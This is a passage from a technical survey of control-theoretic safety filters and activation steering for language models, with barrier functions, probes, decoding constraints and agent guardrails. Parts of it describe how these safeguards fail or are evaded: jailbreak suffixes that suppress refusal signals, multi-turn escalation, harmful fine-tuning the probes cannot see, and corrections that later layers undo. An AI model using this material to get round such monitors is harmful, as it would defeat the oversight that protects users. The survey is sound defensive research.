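That check cannot succeed everywhere, for a reason neither paper mentions. If all the other vectors are held fixed, the rate ḃ varies smoothly as h₁ moves over the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is a closed surface, so ḃ has a maximum on it. At that maximum, a small move of h₁ in any direction along the surface leaves ḃ unchanged to first order, so u has no effect.

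For example, if two tokens lie on a circle at angles φ₁ and φ₂, with equal attention and no feedforward part, the last vector turns toward the first at a speed proportional to sin(φ₁ − φ₂). This speed is greatest when the two are 90 degrees apart. At that angle, moving h₁ along the circle can only push h_last straight inward or outward, and normalisation cancels that push. The determinant test that both papers use does not detect this problem, because M is still a multiple of the identity and its determinant is not zero.

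Silvestre and colleagues' main theorem assumes surjectivity throughout the safe region and a score whose slope is nonzero on and beyond the boundary. Under these assumptions, a permitted u always exists and b never becomes negative. Surjectivity fails at some states, so the result can hold only in a smaller region that excludes them. The paper leaves controller design to later work and reports no experiments.

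### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A filter that only keeps b at zero or above may let it stay at 0.001. A small error in the classifier or in the model of the transformer could then put the true score over the limit. Singh and colleagues therefore enforce a margin m with a Barrier Lyapunov Function, which grows without limit as b falls toward m. One of their choices is

V(b) = ln(b/(b − m)).

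With m = 0.1, V is 0.41 at b = 0.3, 0.69 at b = 0.2, 2.4 at b = 0.11 and 4.6 at b = 0.101. As long as V stays finite, b cannot reach 0.1.

The filter makes V decay toward its value at a target clearance, which is 0.3 in their simulation:

V̇ ≤ −β(V − V(0.3)).

Without a target, V would have to keep shrinking, and b would eventually have to exceed γ. This is impossible because the toxicity score cannot be negative.

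The decay rule sets a minimum rate r(b) for ḃ. With β = 2, r is −0.28 at b = 0.4, zero at 0.3 and 0.115 at 0.2, so the clearance may shrink while it is above the target of 0.3 but must grow once it is below. Close to the margin the required rate becomes small again, about 0.04 at b = 0.11. The guarantee does not depend on a fast recovery there, because b is not allowed to decrease once it is below 0.3.

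Since u affects only the second derivative, the filter applies a barrier condition to the surplus σ = ḃ − r(b). In the simulation this condition is σ̇ ≥ −σ, so a surplus that starts at zero or above stays there. Written out, the condition has the form

a·u ≥ q,

where a measures the effect of u and q collects everything that u does not influence. The allowed inputs form a half-space even if the toxicity score is curved. The closest allowed input to a default u₀ is

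u = u₀ + (max(0, q − a·u₀) / ‖a‖²) a.

This is projection onto a half-space again, but it now corrects the velocity of the first vector.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Singh and colleagues prove that b never falls below its starting value or the target clearance, whichever is lower. The proof needs the following assumptions:

- **A smooth score.** The toxicity score must be twice differentiable, which rules out many neural classifiers. A developer can substitute a smooth approximation. If it is always within 0.03 of the original score, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation leaves 0.07 on the original.
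- **Surjectivity.** Moves of the first vector must be able to change the last vector's velocity in every direction along the ellipsoid.
- **A nonzero slope.** Some small move of the last vector along the ellipsoid must change the score.
- **A suitable start.** The starting clearance must exceed the margin, and ḃ must be at least r(b). A prompt that starts at 0.2 must already be improving at a rate of 0.115. A developer can check this before generation, but the theorem offers nothing for prompts that fail.
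- **Ideal control.** The filter updates u continuously, and u can be arbitrarily large.

The guarantee lasts only while the hidden states remain in a region where surjectivity and the slope condition hold, and the theorem does not ensure that they stay there.

Even a linear score fails the slope condition at some points, because its slope is constant only in flat space. On a closed surface, any smooth score has a highest and a lowest point, where its slope along the surface is zero. In the simulation, the score is 1 − cos φ, where φ is the last vector's angle from the safest direction. Its slope, sin φ, is 0.17 at 10 degrees, 0.017 at 1 degree and zero at 0 degrees.

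So the filter loses control at the safest possible state. Singh and colleagues note that the constraint can still require a correction near this state, and that the correction grows without limit as the slope approaches zero. A linear score on an ellipsoid has zero slope only at these two points, but a curved score can also have saddle points elsewhere in the safe region.

### The simulation

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a model with two tokens on a circle, one attention head and a toxicity score linear in the last token's state. With a limit of 0.5, the safe region extends 60 degrees to either side of the safest direction, and the margin of 0.1 begins at 53 degrees. They ran 150 trials without disturbances, all from starting points that the theorem permits. They then tested disturbances by adding an adversarial push to the first token's velocity, with 40 trials at each strength.

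| Result | Ordinary barrier | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the boundary | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Trials that crossed the boundary | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that broke the 0.1 margin | Not applicable | 1.3% |
| Control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |
| Crossed the boundary, disturbance 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Crossed the boundary, disturbance 0.20 | 78% | 65% |

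The new filter kept a larger distance but used 56 times the control effort. Two of the 150 trials violated the safety margin, which the theorem rules out for continuous control. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation updated the control too rarely near the margin, where the required correction changes sharply, but they did not test this with shorter time steps. States where the first vector has little effect on the last may also have contributed to the high effort.

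The comparison favours the new filter because the ordinary one's target was only b ≥ 0. Lowering its toxicity limit by 0.3 would have given it the same target, since the ordinary barrier condition applied to b − 0.3 also keeps b from falling below 0.3 or its starting value, whichever is lower. The simulation did not test this simpler option, so it does not show that a Barrier Lyapunov Function works better than a stricter limit.

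Singh and colleagues also prove that tightening the constraint restores the guarantee against disturbances of a known maximum size. The simulated filter did not use this tightening. The proof covers only disturbances that enter through the first token, and they give only a sketch for errors in the model of attention or the feedforward parts.

### From the idealised model to a real one

Singh and colleagues say plainly that their guarantees concern the idealised model and do not extend to deployed language models. The main differences are:

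- **Discrete layers.** A model with 32 layers gives the filter at most 32 chances to act, whereas the proof needs continuous updates.
- **Causal masking.** Singh and colleagues list this as an omission, but it is probably the least serious. The last position can attend to every position with or without the mask, so M has the same formula, and Silvestre and colleagues say their results cover both cases.
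- **Sampling.** The proof covers one pass through the layers, so the starting conditions must hold again after every sampled token.
- **Limits on the correction.** If u has a maximum size, there may be no permitted input that satisfies the constraint.
- **Normalisation.** In many current models, attention and the feedforward part each read a normalised copy of the hidden state, while the residual stream itself is not normalised. It is therefore free to leave the ellipsoid.

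Liu and colleagues found that the vectors of a few tokens, usually the first in a document, barely change direction in the middle layers. A filter that keeps moving the first token's vector could therefore produce states that did not occur in training. Nobody has tested how this would affect the generated text, since neither group applied its filter to a pretrained language model.

### Local linearity in real models

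In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) keep the layers discrete and measure how they behave in real models. For each layer, they compute the Jacobian, a matrix describing how a small change in the last token's incoming state changes its outgoing state. If the Jacobian were the same for every prompt, one matrix per layer would be enough to predict the effect of a correction.

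In Gemma-2-2B, they compared 50 Jacobians at each layer. Their similarity score covers only the directions in which a layer responds most strongly, and it is 1 when these match exactly. For unrelated prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. The linear approximation is therefore weakest in the middle of the model, where many steering methods intervene.

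Skifstad and colleagues use these matrices to plan corrections for all layers together, which Cheng and Amo Alonso avoided as too hard for the exact model. Their method adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard technique that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations from a target and squared corrections. It works backward from the last layer and computes a matrix K for each layer in advance. During generation, the correction at a layer is

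(target − v·h) K v,

where v is the direction of the desired behaviour. Unlike a safety filter, this rule also corrects states that are already beyond the target, because it aims at a set value and has no safe region.

The accompanying theorem bounds how far the hidden state can stray from a reference path through the layers. Each layer adds an error from curvature and from the mismatch between the reference path and the model's real behaviour. Later layers and their corrections shrink or amplify this error. If each layer adds an error of 0.1 and halves the earlier errors, the total stays below 0.2, but if it amplifies them by 20 percent, the total can reach 2.6 after ten layers.

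This is a worst-case bound only if the curvature constants are correct. Skifstad and colleagues estimated them from the largest values in a sample, so an unusual prompt could produce larger ones. The bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, but it was looser on jailbreaks and on prompts in another language. The bound also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the reference path, while the steering rule above responds only to the part along v. LiSeCo's guarantee is narrower but exact, because LiSeCo fixes the probe's score at each corrected layer without predicting the next layer's output.

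On prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the method cut the share of toxic outputs from 5.14 to 0.12 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 5.64 to 1.12 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. Accuracy on MMLU stayed about the same in the smaller model and fell by about three points in the larger one. The tracking bound does not cover the toxicity of the finished text, which was judged by an automatic classifier.

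## Whether safe hidden states produce safe text

A filter can keep every hidden state on the safe side of its barrier while the model still writes something harmful. LiSeCo is a good filter for studying this problem because its corrections put the probe's score exactly where the user wants it. If the text still doesn't change, the cause can't be an incomplete correction.

### LiSeCo's effect on the text

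Cheng and Amo Alonso used LiSeCo to make Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B write less toxic text, write less negative text, and switch from English to Spanish. The toxicity and sentiment prompts were the first ten words of existing texts, limited to openings that were not themselves toxic or negative. The uncorrected model had continued half of these openings with toxic or negative text. Each model received 500 prompts for sentiment and 160 to 186 for toxicity. Automatic classifiers scored the continuations, which were up to 100 tokens long.

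The balance lets the test detect whether a method makes text worse as well as whether it improves it. On openings that would have led to safe text anyway, LiSeCo kept the text safe and fluent, while some of the other methods made it less fluent.

When LiSeCo kept every probe score in the permitted range, the text changed in the intended direction. The lower the permitted toxicity score, the fewer toxic continuations the models wrote. But the share of toxic texts did not match the score that LiSeCo enforced. Only the language task covered the whole range, from almost no Spanish to almost all Spanish. Sentiment changed less, and toxicity changed least.

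The probes detected toxicity more accurately than sentiment, but toxicity was harder to control through the hidden states.

Cheng and Amo Alonso also tried the Spanish filter on openings unlike its training data, with 100 of each kind. The table gives the average probability, according to a language classifier, that the continuation was in Spanish.

| Opening | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
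|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Computer code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Gemma often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. The probe's training data contained only English and Spanish, so it wasn't trained to tell Spanish from Portuguese and may have scored states that led to Portuguese as Spanish. A safety barrier could fail in the same way. If its training data contain only one kind of harm, a correction may move the text from that kind of harm to another.

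LiSeCo also worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted trait. Gemma, for example, sometimes wrote several more words of English before switching to Spanish. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that the method is better at preventing an unwanted trait than at correcting it. Their toxicity test excluded prompts that were already toxic, so it did not measure this weakness. The untested case is more important for safety because a jailbreak usually contains the harmful request.

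Cheng and Amo Alonso's condition for extending the guarantee to text can be written as a formula. Let f(h) be the probe's estimate at some layer, let F(h) be the output that the remaining layers produce from h, and let a be the classifier that scores text. The condition is

f(h) = a(F(h)) for every vector h.

The probe would have to reproduce the combined effect of all the nonlinear layers above it, even for vectors that no text produces. The condition also treats F(h) as a finished text, although one pass through the model yields only one token. A weaker condition would be enough for a safety filter, which only needs every state it lets through to lead to safe text. But those states include the corrected ones, and the probe's training data contain no corrected states.

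### Reading a property and controlling it

Changing a probe's reading may not change what the model does, just as pushing down a thermometer's needle does not cool the room. In control engineering, a system is observable if its outputs reveal its state, and controllable if its inputs can change that state. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) discusses versions of these terms for single features of a model. A feature is observable if some function can recover it from the hidden state, and controllable if some edit to the hidden state can make the model carry it forward. An accurate probe shows only that a feature is observable.

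An accurate probe can give a useless correction. For example, suppose the safe states average (1, 1) and the unsafe ones (−1, −1). Within each class, the first entry has variance 1, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Suppose also that the model's behaviour depends only on the first entry and is safe when that entry is positive.

Linear discriminant analysis divides the difference between the averages, (2, 2), by the variances. The result is (2, 8), which points along (1, 4). The midpoint between the classes is the origin, so the barrier is

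b(x, y) = x + 4y.

If both classes are Gaussian, this barrier classifies 98.7 percent of states correctly. It relies mostly on the second entry, which varies less.

The unsafe average (−1, −1) scores −5. The shortest correction is (5/17)·(1, 4), or about (0.29, 1.18), and it moves the state to (−0.71, 0.18). The new score is 0, so the barrier accepts the state. But most of the correction went into the second entry, which does not affect the behaviour. The first entry is still negative, so the behaviour is still unsafe.

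Using a larger margin is a poor fix. To raise the first entry to 0 along the same direction, the filter would have to move the state 4.1 units instead of 1.2, to (0, 3), where the second entry is four standard deviations above its safe average. Moving along the difference between the averages works better. The state reaches the barrier at (0, 0) after 1.4 units, and any further step makes the behaviour safe. The Mahalanobis correction described earlier also moves in this direction, which works here only because the averages differ in the entry that determines the behaviour.

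Something similar happened in a real model. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-70B to use tools less, along a direction that separates two kinds of heading in its reasoning. A linear probe separated the two kinds perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but steering along the probe's direction left average tool use at 1.235. Steering along the plain difference between class averages, scaled to the same length, cut it to 0.235. Rescaling that difference by the spread of each entry, as in the example, did no better. The comparison covers only one layer and one pair of headings.

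Work on medical language models found the same gap for individual cases. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it. About 88 percent of the signal used for steering was shared with computation that the task needed. Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the concept is hard to separate from that computation. These experiments used fixed vectors and did not test corrections that adapt to each state.

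*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a test that developers can run in advance. The effect of adding a vector d to the hidden state depends largely on how d changes the token scores from the model's output stage. A concept can be present in the hidden state even when the direction that separates its classes barely affects those scores, and steering along the difference between the class averages then fails. The study covered 24 pairs of simple concepts. Harmfulness is harder to test this way because it does not correspond to a few particular tokens.

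*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that make a model perform a task even though the model's output stage cannot decode the task's answer from the hidden state. In five of ten such cases, a small neural network could not decode it either. A search limited to directions with accurate probes could therefore miss some that would control behaviour well.

### Harmfulness and refusal

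For safety, the most important case of this gap is between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* derives one direction from harmful and harmless instructions and another from refused and accepted ones. In Llama2, the two directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they are almost perpendicular.

Steering along either direction can make a model refuse harmless instructions. In Llama 3, steering at the best layer produced refusal rates of 94 percent with the harmfulness direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers added a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. Qwen2 began to answer "Certainly" when they steered harmless prompts toward harmfulness, but it generally kept answering "No"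 when they steered toward refusal. Steering harmful prompts away from harmfulness made the model answer "No".

The paper did not test a linear barrier, but its steering results make it plausible that one could lead a model to comply with a harmful request. If a developer fits the barrier to harmful and harmless prompts, correcting the hidden state of a harmful prompt moves it toward the harmless side, so the model may treat the request as harmless. Training on replies reduces this risk, because the safe examples then include refusals of harmful requests. The filters of Chen and colleagues and of Tran and colleagues use states from replies, and both reduced successful attacks on most of the models tested.

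Some jailbreaks exploit the separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals. Adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens optimised to make a model comply) and jailbreak templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. The researchers also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful instructions. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but their harmfulness signal hardly changed, so a probe on that signal would have given nearly the same scores before and after fine-tuning.

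A filter could use the harmfulness direction to decide when to act and the refusal direction to make the correction. This combination would still need testing, because a good detector combined with a fixed vector hardly reduced attacks in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

### Later layers can undo a correction

A correction to a hidden state can fade before it reaches the output, even if its direction is useful. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes hidden states as lying in basins, regions where later layers undo small disturbances. Steering works when it pushes the state into another basin. A safety filter that makes the smallest possible correction moves the state only to the classifier's boundary, which may not be the edge of a basin. Later layers may then undo the correction.

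When Cheng and Amo Alonso applied LiSeCo to different sets of layers, the results only partly fit this account. The table gives the average probability of Spanish for each set.

| Corrected layers | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437 | 0.456 | 0.467 |
| Middle only | 0.783 | 0.456 | 0.574 |
| Last only | 0.400 | 0.446 | 0.416 |
| Layer 8 onward | 0.987 | 0.919 | 0.988 |

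Correcting many layers worked far better than correcting only the middle one, which is consistent with later layers rebuilding the old signal. But rebuilding can't explain why correcting only the last layer worked no better than correcting only the first, because no layer follows the last. The last-layer correction may have failed because its direction separates the languages without raising the scores of Spanish words.

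Models can also return to their original behavior over many tokens. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering pushed models off topic, but in some replies they corrected themselves partway through. The researchers found internal features linked to this self-correction. In the off-topic part of 146 such replies, these features were 4.4 times as active as in replies that stayed on topic. They were still 2.1 times as active after the models returned to the topic, so the steering still had some influence.

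The resistance reduced the effect of steering without removing it. It was helpful in these tests because it brought the model back to the user's question. If that question is harmful, the same tendency could counteract a filter's correction. A filter that checks every token could correct the state again, but only if its probe detects the model's return to the harmful question.

### Attention still reads the uncorrected text

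When a model writes a new token, attention reads stored vectors, called keys and values, from all earlier positions. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) points out that ordinary steering explicitly changes only the current hidden state. If the filter starts acting when the reply begins, it leaves the prompt's keys and values unchanged.

Suppose attention averaged the scores of ten positions. If nine prompt positions score −3 and the filter has raised the tenth to 0, the average is still −2.7. This is only a rough picture, because real attention transforms the hidden states and gives them different weights, but it may help explain why LiSeCo was slow to act on prompts that already showed the unwanted trait.

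Cache steering edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and every later token attends to the edited version. This changes information that a correction to the newest state leaves untouched. It also avoids repeated edits, which can build up over layers and tokens. But the single edit cannot be adjusted if the reply later becomes harmful, and the method has no barrier to detect such a change.

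A correction can also shift attention between positions. Attention compares a query vector from the current position with the key at each earlier position. Adding a vector to the hidden state changes the query, which raises its match with some keys more than others. If two positions each receive half of the attention and the correction raises the first one's score by 1, the split becomes 73 to 27. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) shows that almost any steering vector reroutes some attention, which does harm when it draws attention away from tokens the model relies on. Its proposed method removes the part of the steering effect that would cause this harm. A safety filter could apply the same idea, although the modified correction might no longer be the shortest.

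### Corrections outside the normal range

A probe learns from hidden states that real text produces, and a corrected state is usually not one of them. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, steering almost surely gives hidden states that no prompt can produce. Only finitely many prompts fit within a given maximum length, so their hidden states are separate points in a continuous space, and almost any edit misses all of them. In practice, the corrected state's distance from normal ones matters more than whether a prompt could produce it exactly.

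*RAPTOR* (2026) gives an idea of how large corrections can become. Its steering method adjusted hidden states until a probe gave a probability above 0.9999 or below 0.0001, and it almost always succeeded. The median steering strength was between about 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the dataset and direction, but the largest was 249. A filter that stops at the boundary would need smaller corrections than these extreme targets require, but a strict safety limit would bring it closer to them.

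*Why Steering Works* (2026) models the damage by assuming that normal states lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that the later layers handle states less reliably the farther they lie from it. In a simplified version of its formula, the share of ability that survives a correction of strength m is

D(m) = (1 + m²/L)^(−p),

where L and p depend on the model and the task. With L = 4 and p = 1, half survives at strength 2 and a fifth at strength 4. The formula is a convenient curve fitted to measurements, so it does not predict when a particular reply will break down.

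A linear barrier always corrects along a straight line, but the manifold may be curved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight and curved paths between neighbouring concepts in four settings. Outputs stayed close to the model's natural behaviour along the curved paths but strayed far from it along the straight ones.

Frequent correction can cause similar harm. When Cheng and Amo Alonso corrected every layer instead of starting at layer 8, perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, rose from 11.0 to 21.5 for Llama and from 11.8 to 41.8 for Mistral. The share of Spanish did not improve in either model.

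### Barriers on the choice of tokens

All these failures arise because the filter edits a vector and relies on the rest of the model to respond as intended. A filter can instead leave the hidden states alone and restrict which tokens the model may pick. Miyaoka and Inoue did this with CBF-LLM, a filter that applies the discrete barrier condition to the text itself. If x is the text so far and t is a candidate token, the filter allows t only if

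b(x followed by t) ≥ (1 − α) · b(x).

The filter sets the probability of every token it rejects to zero and rescales the rest. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the filter rejects the first, the others rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest change to the probabilities that satisfies the constraint, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

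In their experiment, Llama 3 8B had to write positive text. The barrier was a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". They chose 50 five-token openings that the classifier rated positive but the unfiltered model had continued in a non-positive way. The model then continued each opening for up to 30 tokens, and a separate language model rated how natural and positive the results were.

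| Filter | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| α = 1 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| α = 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| α = 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| α = 0 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

Setting α = 1 only keeps the score from becoming negative, while α = 0 prevents any decrease. Most settings increased the time per token by about a fifth, but α = 0 made generation almost five times slower because so few tokens passed the filter.

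This design has no correction that later layers could undo, and every hidden state comes from real text. But the classifier's rating can still differ from what the text means. The filter requires the classifier to rate every text as positive, yet the separate judge's average rose only from 0.242 to about 0.37 at most settings. At α = 0 the judge's average was much higher, but one sample ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa", which raises the score without making a sensible reply.

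The classifier also has to classify unfinished sentences, although it was trained on complete texts. A fragment such as "It is a" provides little evidence, and the classifier may reject a sentence that starts badly and ends well. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried a version that checks three tokens at a time. With two candidate sequences per step, it produced no non-positive texts, while a method that picked the better of two candidates without a constraint produced them 30 percent of the time. With five candidates, neither method produced any. The three-token filter took 0.157 to 0.419 seconds per token, depending on the number of candidates.

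### Predicting how the reply will end

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) deals with unfinished text more directly. Its filter estimates V, the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the unfiltered model continues from the current point, and allows a token only if V stays at or above a threshold c.

If V is exact, there is a limit on how often the filter disturbs replies that would have been safe anyway. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 unfiltered replies to a prompt are safe, and that c = 0.3. Whenever V drops below 0.3, the reply has a chance of more than 70 percent of ending unsafely. Only 100 replies are unsafe, so V can drop that low in at most 100/0.7, or about 143, of them. At most 43 of those end safely, which is 4.8 percent of the 900 safe replies. For a single prompt with a share p of safe replies, the general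 bound is

(c / (1 − c)) · ((1 − p) / p).

The filter also guarantees that each partial reply still has a probability of at least c of ending safely. This guarantee is weak at c = 0.3. Raising c strengthens it but also causes more unnecessary interventions.

In practice V is unknown, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a small neural network that reads the model's hidden states. The filter uses these states only to decide whether to accept or reject tokens. If the estimate for a state is wrong, the filter can still let harmful text through. To restore the limit on needless interventions, they choose c using held-out safe replies, but this calibration does not limit how many harmful replies the filter misses.

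The filter raised the share of harmless replies from 84 to 93.5 percent on one dataset, from 76 to 93.5 percent on another and from 86 to 92.5 percent on a third. Controlled decoding, which makes tokens with a high V more likely instead of banning the others, reached 90.5, 79.5 and 88.5 percent. Adding random noise to the estimates of V usually lowered the filter's results by a few points, but it still did better than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons.

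These gains came at settings that allowed the filter to intervene in up to 45, 85 and 65 percent of safe replies on the three datasets. The same language model labelled the training replies and judged the results, so the evaluation would not reveal any systematic errors in its judgments. If every token the filter samples falls below c, it picks the one with the highest V, even though that token is below the threshold. Generation takes about as long as with the other methods compared, but all of them need extra computation to evaluate candidate tokens.

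### Barriers over conversations

A conversation can become dangerous even if each message looks acceptable. A user might ask about working in a fireworks factory, then about the production process, then how that process differs from making a bomb. A filter that judges one reply at a time may detect the danger only at the end.

In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu treat each turn as a time step. They convert every message into a vector with a separate embedding model and train a neural network to update a summary of the conversation. A second network predicts from this summary and the user's next message whether the reply will be unsafe. If the predicted risk is too high, the filter rejects the message before the language model answers. In the 2026 version, they add a comparison with lightweight guard models and report a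 better balance of safety, helpfulness and needless refusals.

Hu, Robey and Liu prove that the conversation stays safe if the barrier condition holds, both now and at the next turn, for the worst message that a user could plausibly send. Nobody can search through all such messages, so they use messages from known attack methods and assume that these are the worst. A new kind of attack can break this assumption. The filter covers whole conversations rather than single replies, but the proof applies to the learned model of the conversation, and the learned summary may fail to capture how the language model really responds.

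### Recovery policies for agents

When a language model acts on the world, harmless text can cause harm, and so can refusing to act. For example, if a model has steered a car toward an obstacle, declining to answer does not remove the danger. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail called ReGuard that predicts such situations and takes over with a recovery policy, which is trained to choose safe actions.

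ReGuard measures safety by outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. For each proposed action, it estimates the smallest safety margin that would occur if a recovery policy took over after that action. If this margin is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses a different one. Pandya and colleagues trained the estimator and the recovery policy together in simulators, using a model with only one billion parameters.

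In a text-only driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 39.5 percent, and a guardrail with access to the simulator's true state succeeded in 85.2 percent. In a shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and ReGuard's base model succeeded from five.

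Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. They paired it with a recovery policy that had succeeded in 81.9 percent of runs when it drove the whole way. The combination did little better than no guardrail, because the monitor raised the alarm too late for the recovery policy to help.

ReGuard closes the gap between text and its consequences where a simulator can measure those consequences, but many harms have no such simulator. For example, no simulator can show what a reader will eventually do with instructions for making a weapon. ReGuard's predictions can also be wrong. In the driving test, it recognised only 56 percent of the actions from which its recovery policy could not save the car.

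When the model can only give advice, correct advice also does not guarantee a safe outcome. In a further driving test, Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct action to recommend to a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard's advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, success rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent, and 57.1 percent of runs still failed.
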